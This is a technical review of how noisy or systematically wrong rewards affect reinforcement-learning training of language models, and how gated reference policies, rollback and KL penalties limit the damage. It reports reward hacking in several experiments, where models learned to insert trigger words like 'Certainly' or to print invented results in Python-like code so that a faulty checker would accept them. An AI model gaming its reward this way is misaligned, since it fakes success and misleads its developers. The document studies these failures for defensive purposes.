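# Rollback and update thresholds for the reference policy in reinforcement learning with noisy or wrong rewards

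## What goes wrong when the reward is wrong, and the parts of an anchored training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and from written examples. They may want programs that work on every input, or answers that help the person who asked, but measuring this for every response is usually impractical and sometimes impossible, so they train on a score that is easier to obtain. If that score is wrong, training reinforces the wrong behaviour over hundreds or thousands of updates.

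One defence against noisy or wrong rewards is to keep a trusted earlier version of the model as a reference. Developers replace the reference only when a separate check shows an improvement above a set threshold, and they go back to the reference when performance falls.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In each turn of the loop, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The next turn starts from the adjusted policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, compares each response with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.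 If two of eight responses score 1 and six score 0, the two get +1.73 and the six get −0.58. If all eight score the same, each gets zero, and the scores for that prompt don't change the policy.

The *true reward* is the score that designers want to raise, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training uses in its place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model. To build one, developers have people compare two responses to the same prompt, then fit a model that tends to score the preferred response higher (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The fit assumes that each response has an unobserved quality, and that the difference in quality sets the probability of each choice. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the proxy is a *verifier*, an automatic check such as an answer key or a set of unit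 tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward.

The usual protection against reward hacking is a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the model, the *reference policy*. *KL divergence* measures the distance. For a policy π and a reference π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

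where the sum runs over all responses y. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 lies about 0.37 from the reference, and an identical policy lies at 0. A *KL penalty* subtracts this quantity from the reward after multiplying it by a strength β. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. The reference is most often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same run. A trust region is a different device: it limits how far a single update may move the policy from the version just before it.

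Liu and colleagues note that the penalty stabilizes learning when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. How much protection it gives follows from a formula that Lambert derives for the policy that maximizes the penalized reward r:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

The best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the proxy reward. The formula doesn't include the true reward, so the penalty limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy but doesn't affect the direction.

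### Random and systematic errors

How much harm a wrong reward does depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's error random when its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, for instance when the verifier rejects one in five correct answers by chance. An error is systematic when it depends on the content of the prompt or response, for instance when the verifier accepts every answer that includes a certain word.

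Systematic reward errors accumulate over many updates. Suppose a type of wrong response makes up 5 percent of a policy's output, and reward errors shift its log-odds by 0.01 in each update. If the direction of each shift is random, the typical net shift after 500 updates is about 0.22, which moves the share to roughly 6 percent (or 4). If every shift is upward, the total is 5 and the share rises to 89 percent. Real training is worse in one respect, because a policy that produces more of the faulty responses also collects more of the faulty reward in the next batch.

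A verifier's *true-positive rate* is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses it accepts. The *Youden index*, J, is the first rate minus the second. A verifier that accepts 80 of 100 correct responses and 30 of 100 wrong ones has J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a correct response receives 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1, one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate has a negative J.

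In January 2026 Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to training with GRPO. They follow p, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, p changes over time as

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. With J above zero wrong answers die out, with J at zero nothing systematic happens, and with J below zero wrong answers take over. The size of J changes only the speed. By their estimate, training at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

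They tested this on Python programming tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using 10,239 training problems, 594 validation problems and five runs per setting. They randomly flipped the verdicts of real unit tests to reach a chosen J. The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 updates, the model solved 20.8 percent when trained on clean verdicts, 18.6 percent at J = 0.7 and 13.4 percent at J = 0. At J = −0.1, where the verifier was only slightly worse than chance, the model lost nearly all of its ability at the task and solved 0.16 percent.

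The experiment supports the sign rule better than the claim that noise does not change the end point. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 percent when all the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 percent when all were acceptances of wrong ones. Both are well short of 20.8 percent, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer training would close the gap. Their equation does account for the difference between the two results. On a problem the model solves 13 percent of the time, σ is about 0.19 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so early updates move the policy more than twice as far when the errors are rejections.

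Rad and colleagues then add a KL penalty to the equation. (This part is theory, since they ran their experiments with β = 0.) The policy now settles where the reward and the penalty balance, instead of running to an extreme. At any finite β, it gives fewer wrong answers than the reference if J is positive and more if J is negative. Suppose the reference answers correctly half the time, and the verifier gives correct answers an average reward of 0.5 and wrong answers 0.6, so that J = −0.1. By Lambert's formula, the best policy is then wrong 52.5 percent of the time with β = 1 and 73 percent of the time with β = 0.1. A larger β reduces the damage from a bad reward, but it also reduces what the policy can learn from a good one.

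### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The sign rule assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt have the same chance of passing. Egashira and colleagues dropped this assumption in May 2026. They used sums of several decimal numbers, which are trivial to check exactly, and added errors to the checker by hand. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 updates with a close relative of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each trained model got right on a single attempt. Before training, the figures were 20.6 and 16.2, respectively.

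| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: accepts half of all wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: rejects half of all correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Systematic: rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Systematic: accepts answers within 10 percent of the true sum | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Systematic: accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
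| Systematic: accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo lost 13.5 points in the worst case. Systematic rejections also only delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic acceptances did the serious damage, making accuracy either plateau or collapse. Under the tolerance rule, nearly every response passed by about update 50. The scores within each group were then alike, so GRPO had nothing to compare and accuracy plateaued. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of otherwise normal working, and accuracy again levelled off early. With "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and print an invented result instead of working out the answer,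 and accuracy collapsed.

J does not predict this collapse. A checker whose only fault is to accept some wrong answers has a true-positive rate of 1, so its J equals one minus the false-positive rate and can never be negative. Under the equation of Rad and colleagues, performance could therefore stall here but not fall. It falls because some wrong answers earn more reward than others. Early in training, an ordinary attempt by Qwen earns about 0.2 on average, since one attempt in five is correct, while a response containing "python" earns 1 every time. The update therefore favours the word and whatever tends to appear with it.

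The outcome depends on how good the responses containing the trigger are and how often the trigger appears. Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, scored by the exact checker, of the responses that contain it. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They tested dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value faded away. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8 percent of the untrained model's responses and the second in 5.9 percent. Final accuracy was 2 percent with "reason step by" and 89 percent with "let me verify".

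The error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict the results either. When Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance band, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the true sum, the initial false-positive rate fell but the results got worse.

All of these errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass those tests, and they pass every time. Zhang chose the main comparison and its success criterion before collecting the data. Two groups of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems for 400 updates, with five random seeds each. One group used the original tests as its reward, and the other used a stricter suite with about 105 tests per problem. Neither used a KL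 penalty.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, which Zhang always scored with the stricter kind of test, the gap between the groups was 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 0.75, below the preset margin of 1.5. The share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow during training. It did not grow in fresh runs of 800 updates on two other models either, though Zhang calculates that for one of them there was a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points. When Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the first model that had been counted as falsely rewarded, 47.57 percent were actually wrong, so part of the inflation was an artefact of the stricter tests. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the original tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without causing new ones.

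The three studies disagree. According to Rad and colleagues, a positive J is enough for wrong answers to decline, but Egashira and colleagues produced collapse without J ever going negative. Zhang's errors were systematic acceptances of wrong answers, the kind that did the damage in the arithmetic experiments, yet they did no measurable harm. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain most of the disagreement by whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. A magic word works on every prompt, while a wrong program that passes three tests works on only one problem. In the largest cluster of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. This explanation fits the evidence, but Zhang's result covers only short runs with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find a pattern that these models missed.

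A second disagreement is over whether random errors lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi conclude that they do when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty is used. In one study they review, by El Mansouri, the loss from random flips ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although an unusual training set-up may explain part of it. In another, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the verdicts were flipped (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. Such exceptions are hard to judge because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

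Nothing a developer can measure before training reliably distinguishes harmless reward errors from disastrous ones, which is the reason to check the policy itself during training.

### The anchored loop

The generic scheme wraps the training loop in a second, slower one:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy as the reference policy and record its *validation score*, its performance on held-out tasks.
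2. Train a candidate from it on the proxy reward for a set number of updates, with or without a KL penalty.
3. Measure the candidate's validation score, separately from the training reward.
4. If the candidate beats the reference by at least the *update threshold*, promote it. It becomes the new reference policy.
5. If the gain is smaller, keep the old reference.
6. If the score has fallen, *roll back*: restore the earlier saved weights and train again from there.

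The test in step 4 is the *gate*. Making the current policy the new reference is a *reference reset*, which developers can also do without a gate.

*Learning When to Refine* (Tong, 2026) uses a small version of the scheme outside language models. The policy decides how many corrections, out of a limited budget, to spend at each step of a learned physics simulation. A KL term keeps each update close to the previous policy. Tong then measures the error on held-out simulations and restores the old parameters unless the error has fallen. The final policy had 5.37 percent less error than a competing method on one benchmark and 2.31 percent less on another, but the two methods differed only in how they valued corrections, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the rollback check.

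Anyone who builds such a loop has to choose what to measure, how large to make the threshold, what to restore, and what to change before the next attempt.

The choice of measurement matters most, because a gate based on the proxy reward inherits the proxy's errors. In the "python" runs, the proxy reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to almost zero. That policy would have passed a gate on the proxy but failed one on exact checking. Even with a perfect measurement, a gate that compares a candidate with its predecessor can stop a collapse but can't show that a better reward would have improved the policy more. Any such gate would have accepted the "Certainly" run, which took Qwen from 20.6 to 64.3 percent, although a better reward would have led to 85.6. When the reward comes from the model's own majority vote, there may be no trusted score to use in the gate.

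A single score can also hide losses elsewhere. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, formalizes the gate as two comparisons. A candidate must beat the current version by a minimum meaningful amount on at least one main objective. On every protected ability, it may lose no more than a fixed margin relative to a reference that stays the same from one candidate to the next. Without a fixed reference, small losses could add up. If each promotion may lower a score by one point relative to the previous version, ten promotions may lower it by ten points without failing any check. Lonkar therefore requires a separate test before anyone replaces the reference, and fresh test samples for each frozen candidate. Lonkar has not tried this mathematical framework on a real agent.

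The threshold has to be larger than the noise in the measurement. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that try to improve from records of their own work, includes a gate with a threshold of zero, so any drop in score on its 20 validation tasks triggers a rollback. In control runs with a frozen policy, scores still fell between two passes, from 45 to 40 percent, from 60 to 45, and from 55 to 30. If each task were a coin toss, two passes over 20 tasks would typically differ by about 16 points, so a gate of this size mostly measures chance. The practitioners' rules in *What Broke & Why* (2026) are stricter. They require a checkpoint's gain to exceed what differences between random seeds can explain, on at least 500 samples and with the same evaluation script as the base model, and they cap KL divergence. A separate statistical literature addresses how far above the noise to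 set the threshold.

Restoring the weights restores only part of the state of a training run. Most optimizers keep running averages of recent gradients, and a developer who restores the weights but keeps those averages starts the new attempt with momentum from the failed one. Similarly, if a reference reset has already tied the KL penalty to the degraded policy, the penalty will pull the restored weights back toward that policy. Some systems deliberately test only one part before accepting a change. *VACE* (2026) alternates between training an agent's weights and revising its harness (the prompts, tools and code around the model). It accepts a revised harness only if the new version performs strictly better than the old one, but it keeps every weight update, including bad ones. Lonkar points out that restoring an earlier configuration cannot undo an action that an agent has already taken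 in the world.

Restoring everything returns the run to the point where the trouble began. If the cause was bad luck in sampling, a second attempt with new samples may well succeed. If the cause was a systematic error, the same reward will push the restored policy the same way, and the loop will alternate between failure and rollback until someone changes the reward, the data or the strength of the penalty. The change also has to be large enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on some updates. Doing this on one update in ten turned most plateaus into delays. In the case that collapsed, one in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one in two. Even then, the policy usually kept its trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

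## Trust-region methods under a wrong reward, compared with a gated reference policy on one small problem

An update can make a policy worse even when every reward is correct, because it uses data from the old policy, which contain little about situations that only the new policy will reach. Trust-region methods reduce this risk by keeping each new policy close to the previous one. RLHF and RLVR inherited such limits from work on simulated robots and video games, where researchers evaluated policies with the same reward they trained on. When the training reward is wrong, the limits still slow the policy's changes, but they don't prevent it from learning the wrong behavior.

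### Limiting the size of an update

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) studies an agent that takes an action in each of a series of states. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is below 1. The *advantage* of an action is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average from the same state. One way to improve a policy is to switch in every state to the action with the highest estimated advantage. But if the estimated state values are off by up to e, the only guarantee is that performance falls by no more than 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and performance on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 gives a limit of 1.98, which is larger than the whole scale and therefore guarantees nothing.

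Their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, moves only part of the way. The new policy follows the old policy π with probability 1 − α and a proposed policy π′ with probability α. Its performance η, the average discounted reward, then satisfies

η(π_new) − η(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ G − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

Here G is the average advantage of the actions that π′ takes in the states that π visits, and M is the largest absolute value of that advantage in any single state. If the agent kept visiting the same states, G would measure the gain. The subtracted term accounts for the change in visited states and shrinks with α, so a small enough α guarantees an improvement whenever G is positive.

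The algorithm has an update threshold. It assumes that the routine proposing π′ comes within ε of the largest possible G. Kakade and Langford estimate G to within ε/3 from new trials and stop if the estimate is below 2ε/3. Otherwise, G must be at least ε/3, and they choose α so that the update raises η by at least ε²/(72R), where R is the maximum reward. Since η cannot exceed R, there are at most 72R²/ε² updates. For R = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2, each accepted update raises η by at least 0.00125, and there are at most 800 updates. The guarantee holds with a probability that the user sets in advance.

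This is a gate, but it measures improvement on the training reward, from starting states that the designer picks to cover the problem evenly. Kakade and Langford point out that a single update cannot, in general, improve performance both from those states and from the task's own starting states.

Mixing policies is awkward with neural networks. In 2015, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the bound to any pair of policies. They measure the change by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a policy moves 10 percentage points of probability from some responses to others, the distance is 0.1. Their bound is

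η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − [4γM/(1 − γ)²] · D².

L is the new policy's performance calculated as if it visited the same states as the old one, M is now the largest absolute advantage of any action, and D is the largest total variation distance in any state. Since D² is never more than the KL divergence, the KL divergence can replace D². When the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals the old policy's performance. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore performs at least as well as the old policy.

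The argument assumes exact advantages and requires a very large penalty. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the coefficient of D² is 39,600, so the policy would barely move. The practical algorithm instead maximizes L subject to a cap on the average KL divergence from the previous policy, which allows useful steps but gives up the strict guarantee. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration with function approximation, such as a neural network, yet keeps the guarantee at every step.

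PPO (proximal policy optimization) is simpler. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) score each sampled action by

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ),

where A is the action's advantage and ρ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of the interval. With c = 0.2, an action that has a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. The ratio can still leave the interval, since clipping only removes the incentive to push it further. Taking the minimum preserves the incentive to undo a change that made things worse.

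On seven simulated robot tasks, with 21 runs per setting, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The best of several KL penalties scored 0.74. Training with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, mainly because it did far worse than random on one task. These penalties measured KL from the previous policy, unlike the usual penalty in RLHF. The experiment used the simulator's reward for both training and scoring, so it shows that clipping stabilizes learning from a correct reward but doesn't test clipping with a wrong one.

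### What the guarantees leave out

In the TRPO paper, the "true objective" is the expected sum of whatever reward the user supplies. The paper calls it "true" only to distinguish it from the approximation L. If the supplied reward is a proxy, the theorem guarantees that the expected sum of the proxy will not fall.

The gap is easiest to see when a complete response counts as a single action, a common simplification in theory about language models. There are no later states, so γ is effectively 0, the penalty terms in both bounds vanish, and L is exact. An update of any size that raises L raises the average proxy reward by the same amount, but it may lower the true reward. The penalty terms account for changes in the states the policy visits, but neither bound accounts for errors in the reward.

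Such a term is easy to derive. Let the proxy reward of each response differ from its true reward by at most E. When the policy moves from π to π′, the change in average true reward is

(change in average proxy reward) − Σ (π′(y) − π(y)) · error(y).

The sum is at most E times the total absolute change in probability. That total is twice the total variation distance D, so the sum is at most 2ED. An update that does not lower the proxy reward can therefore still lower the true reward by up to 2ED. A developer who sees only the proxy needs a proxy gain larger than 2ED to be sure that the true reward improved.

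To bound the loss over many updates, suppose that each has a KL divergence of at most δ. *Pinsker's inequality* states that D² is at most half the KL divergence, a tighter relation than the one in the TRPO paper. Each update then moves the policy by at most √(δ/2), and T updates can hide a total loss of up to

2ET · √(δ/2) = ET · √(2δ).

The total hidden loss can't exceed 2E, because the distance between any two policies is at most 1. The first PPO update that Schulman and colleagues plot for a simulated hopping robot has a KL divergence of about 0.02. If δ = 0.02 and E = 0.1, one update can hide a loss of at most 0.02, but ten can hide 0.2, the maximum. Halving the permitted distance per update would double the number of updates needed to reach that maximum.

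In this worst case, every update moves toward the same overrated responses, and systematic reward errors can come close to it. The changes that clipping allows add up in a similar way, because the ratios are always measured from the policy that collected the latest batch. A response whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per update goes from 1 percent to 95 percent in 25 updates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already observed the pattern in language models. To avoid paying for human labels throughout, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, used each as a proxy, and trained policies against the proxies with PPO and no KL penalty. The gold reward first rose and then fell. It closely followed

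gold reward = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula the peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. PPO's limit on each update was in force throughout and did not prevent the fall. KL divergence from the start grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew about linearly, as it would if each update moved the policy a similar distance in the same direction.

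### A penalty measured from a fixed reference

A penalty measured from a fixed reference policy limits the trained policy's total distance from that reference. If the penalty keeps the KL divergence from the starting policy below K, the hidden loss is at most E√(2K), no matter how many updates training takes.

Lambert's formula for the policy that maximizes the penalized reward can be proved in a few lines. Written as an equation, it is

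π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this into the average reward minus the KL penalty, the reference policy cancels, and the objective for any policy π becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is a constant, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses the formula to compare two outputs. Their odds under π* equal their odds under the reference times exp(difference in proxy reward / β). If two outputs are equally likely under the reference and the worse one has the higher proxy reward, the optimal policy gives the worse one a higher probability.

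A reference reset changes the total distance that the penalty permits. Suppose training reaches the optimum exactly, the result becomes the new reference, and training starts again with the same reward and the same β. The second optimum is

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β),

and after T rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(Tr/β). This is the optimum of a single round from the original reference with β divided by T. Ten resets at β = 1 and one optimization at β = 0.1 lead to the same policy. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, derive this equality, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, obtain the same sequence of policies from the theory of mirror descent, a general optimization method.

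If resets lead to the same end point, any advantage must come from making it easier to reach. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a correct reward in which a basic policy-gradient method, with or without a fixed reference, first makes the best response extremely rare and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. A fixed penalty must be weak to allow a large improvement, and a weak penalty does not prevent this loss. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round because each round needs only a small improvement, and these improvements add up. Huang and colleagues also prove that after t exact rounds, the average reward is within β · log(C)/t of the maximum, where C measures how many samples the starting model needs, on average, to produce an optimal response. "Optimal" here means having the highest supplied reward, so if the proxy gives its top score to an exploit,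 the theorem describes how quickly the policy converges on the exploit.

Real training does not reach each optimum exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared resets with a single stage at a correspondingly weaker penalty and found roughly the predicted similarity in proxy reward. The true reward, however, was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes this to the path that optimization takes, since the formula for the optimum cannot explain it. The equality is therefore a guide to how far resets let a policy drift, and an unreliable predictor of the true reward at a given proxy reward. (Long training runs with resets provide more evidence on this.)

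### Combining the two

Standard RLHF uses both devices, a penalty measured from the starting model and a limit measured from the current one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two increasingly conflict. The next policy has to stay close to both models, and as the current policy moves away from the starting model, fewer policies satisfy both conditions. They replace the pair with a weighted penalty,

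β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ],

where π₀ is the starting model, π_t is the current policy, and α now sets the weight on the starting model. This is equivalent to a single penalty measured from a blend of the two, and the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp( r(y)/β ).

At α = 1 the reference is fixed, and at α = 0 it resets after every update. The formula also shows where repeated updates lead. If the current policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(s·r), the next is proportional to π₀ · exp(s′·r), with s′ = (1 − α)s + 1/β. For any α above zero, s settles at 1/(αβ). The blend therefore ends at the same policy as a fixed reference with strength αβ, although it gets there in smaller steps. Only at α = 0 does s grow without limit. (This assumes exact updates and a reward on a constant scale, whereas He and colleagues rescale the rewards in each batch.)

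Their experiments are broadly consistent with this. In a test of helpfulness with 1,000 prompts, a judge model chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's 80.9 percent of the time after standard PPO and 88.4 percent after PPO with the combined penalty. He and colleagues developed a method that fits the formula directly by supervised learning on weighted samples. Averaged over three tasks, its win rate against the starting model was 92.4 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarization, where the rates were 98.3 and 83.0 percent. On harmlessness they were nearly equal, at 85.8 and 85.5 percent.

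Lowering α raised the measured performance but also made the answers longer. At α = 0, with no weight on the starting model, the model began to hack the reward. Its answers were needlessly long, and 8 percent of them lacked the marker that ends a response. This happened even though the penalty still limited each update, since all of it was now measured from the current policy. A small weight on the starting model avoided this failure, but the win rates can't establish how small that weight can safely be, because they come from judge models that may favour long answers.

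Clipping does not replace the fixed reference either. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the KL penalty determines the policy that training aims for, while clipping limits the influence of samples whose probabilities have changed a lot since the data were collected.

### Three responses to one prompt

A problem small enough to solve exactly shows how trust-region methods differ from a gated reference policy. A policy has three possible responses to a single prompt: a poor one, a good one, and an exploit that the proxy reward overrates.

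| | Poor | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Starting probability | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The proxy is wrong about only one response in a hundred, and it correctly ranks the good response above the poor one. The average true reward equals the probability of the good response.

Each round of training finds the exact optimum for β = 1, which becomes the new reference. The update multiplies the good response's probability by e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the exploit's by e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. In the first round, the weights before rescaling are 0.79, 0.544 and 0.045. They sum to 1.378, so the probability of the good response becomes 0.544/1.378 = 0.394. Further rounds give the following.

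| Round | Poor | Good (true reward) | Exploit | Average proxy reward | KL from previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.790 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.215 | – |
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.394 | 0.033 | 0.443 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.599 | 0.081 | 0.721 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.704 | 0.158 | 0.940 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.694 | 0.256 | 1.078 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.611 | 0.372 | 1.170 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.497 | 0.499 | 1.244 | 0.036 |
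| 10 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 1.441 | 0.015 |

Training on the wrong reward raises true reward for the first three rounds, because it mostly replaces poor responses with good ones. The exploit's probability grows relative to the good response's by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 per round, but it starts at one-twentieth of the good response's probability and needs six rounds to catch up. True reward peaks earlier, during the fourth round. Along this path, a response gains probability only while its proxy reward exceeds the policy's average. In the fourth round that average passes 1, the good response's proxy reward, and the good response starts losing probability.

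J, the average reward of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, can change sign during training even if the proxy stays the same. In this example, it falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.20 after round three and −0.25 after round four, as the wrong responses shift from almost all poor to mostly exploits.

With a fixed reference and β = 1, true reward stays at the first round's 0.39, however long training continues. With unrestricted resets, it rises to 0.70 after three rounds but falls to 0.12 after ten. A gate that measures true reward exactly and promotes a candidate only if it gains at least 0.02 accepts the first three rounds, which gain 0.19, 0.20 and 0.11. It rejects the fourth, which loses 0.01, so the reference stays at 0.70.

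The same gate would be useless if it used proxy reward, because the average proxy reward rises in every round, by 0.03 even in the tenth. The gate would first reject a candidate in round 12, and only because little proxy reward was left to gain. By then, the true reward of the reference had fallen to 0.08.

#### A step limit cannot pick out the harmful rounds

The first helpful round moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.12, and the first harmful round moves it by 0.06, so any KL cap that allows the first helpful round also allows the first harmful one. Measuring KL in the direction TRPO uses, from the old policy to the new one, gives 0.11 and 0.07, which leaves the order unchanged. Every harmful round in the example moves the policy less than any of the three helpful rounds, because fewer poor responses are left to replace.

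A tighter cap would only make the policy follow the same path, through the same peak in true reward, in smaller steps. If an update maximizes the proxy reward subject to a cap on the new policy's KL divergence from the old, the solution is again the old policy multiplied by exp(r/β), with β chosen to meet the cap. A constant cap can even make the harmful steps larger. An update from the policy after round three that used the full 0.12 would lower the true reward to 0.66, compared with 0.69 in the table.

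The accumulated-error bound doesn't help to find the peak either. Adding a constant to every proxy reward changes nothing, so the exploit's error of 1.5 can count as an error of 0.75 in each direction, which makes E = 0.75. In round four, the policy moves a total variation distance of 0.099, so the change in true reward can fall short of the proxy's gain by up to 0.148. The proxy gains 0.138 and the true reward changes by −0.010, which is the worst case that the bound allows. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the helpful rounds improve the true reward. In round one, the proxy gains 0.23, but the possible shortfall is 0.33. A rule that accepted only rounds with a guaranteed true improvement would therefore never leave the starting policy.

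#### The gate finds a stopping point that a fixed penalty must know in advance

Three resets at β = 1 are equivalent to one optimization at β = 1/3, so a fixed reference with β = 1/3 also reaches 0.70 without a gate. The best fixed β, about 0.30, reaches 0.71, but it is hard to choose. A β of 1 gives 0.39 and a β of 0.1 gives 0.12, and the proxy reward doesn't show which is too strong and which is too weak.

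The right β also depends on how common the exploit is, which developers usually don't know. If the exploit's initial probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, with the difference added to the poor response, the gated loop stops after four rounds at a true reward of 0.90, while a fixed β of 1/3 reaches only 0.82. If the initial probability is 0.05, the gate stops after two rounds at 0.46, while the same fixed β overshoots and ends at 0.43. The gate adapts because it uses information that the fixed penalty doesn't use. With the rarer exploit, however, the gate rejects a fifth round that would have raised true reward by another 0.018, just below its threshold.

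Developers could search for a good β by training several models and comparing their true reward. That would work here, but it would require several complete runs and the same trusted measurement as the gate. Gao and colleagues found a similar equivalence in their experiments, where the penalty acted like early stopping. For a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty's strength. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they could not explain why PPO's limit on recent change seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

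#### Rollback alone is early stopping

After the gate rejects round four, rollback restores the policy with a true reward of 0.70. If the reward, the data and β stay the same, the next attempt produces the same candidate at 0.69, and the gate rejects it again. The restored policy is a good stopping point, but the loop can't improve on it without a change to one of these inputs.

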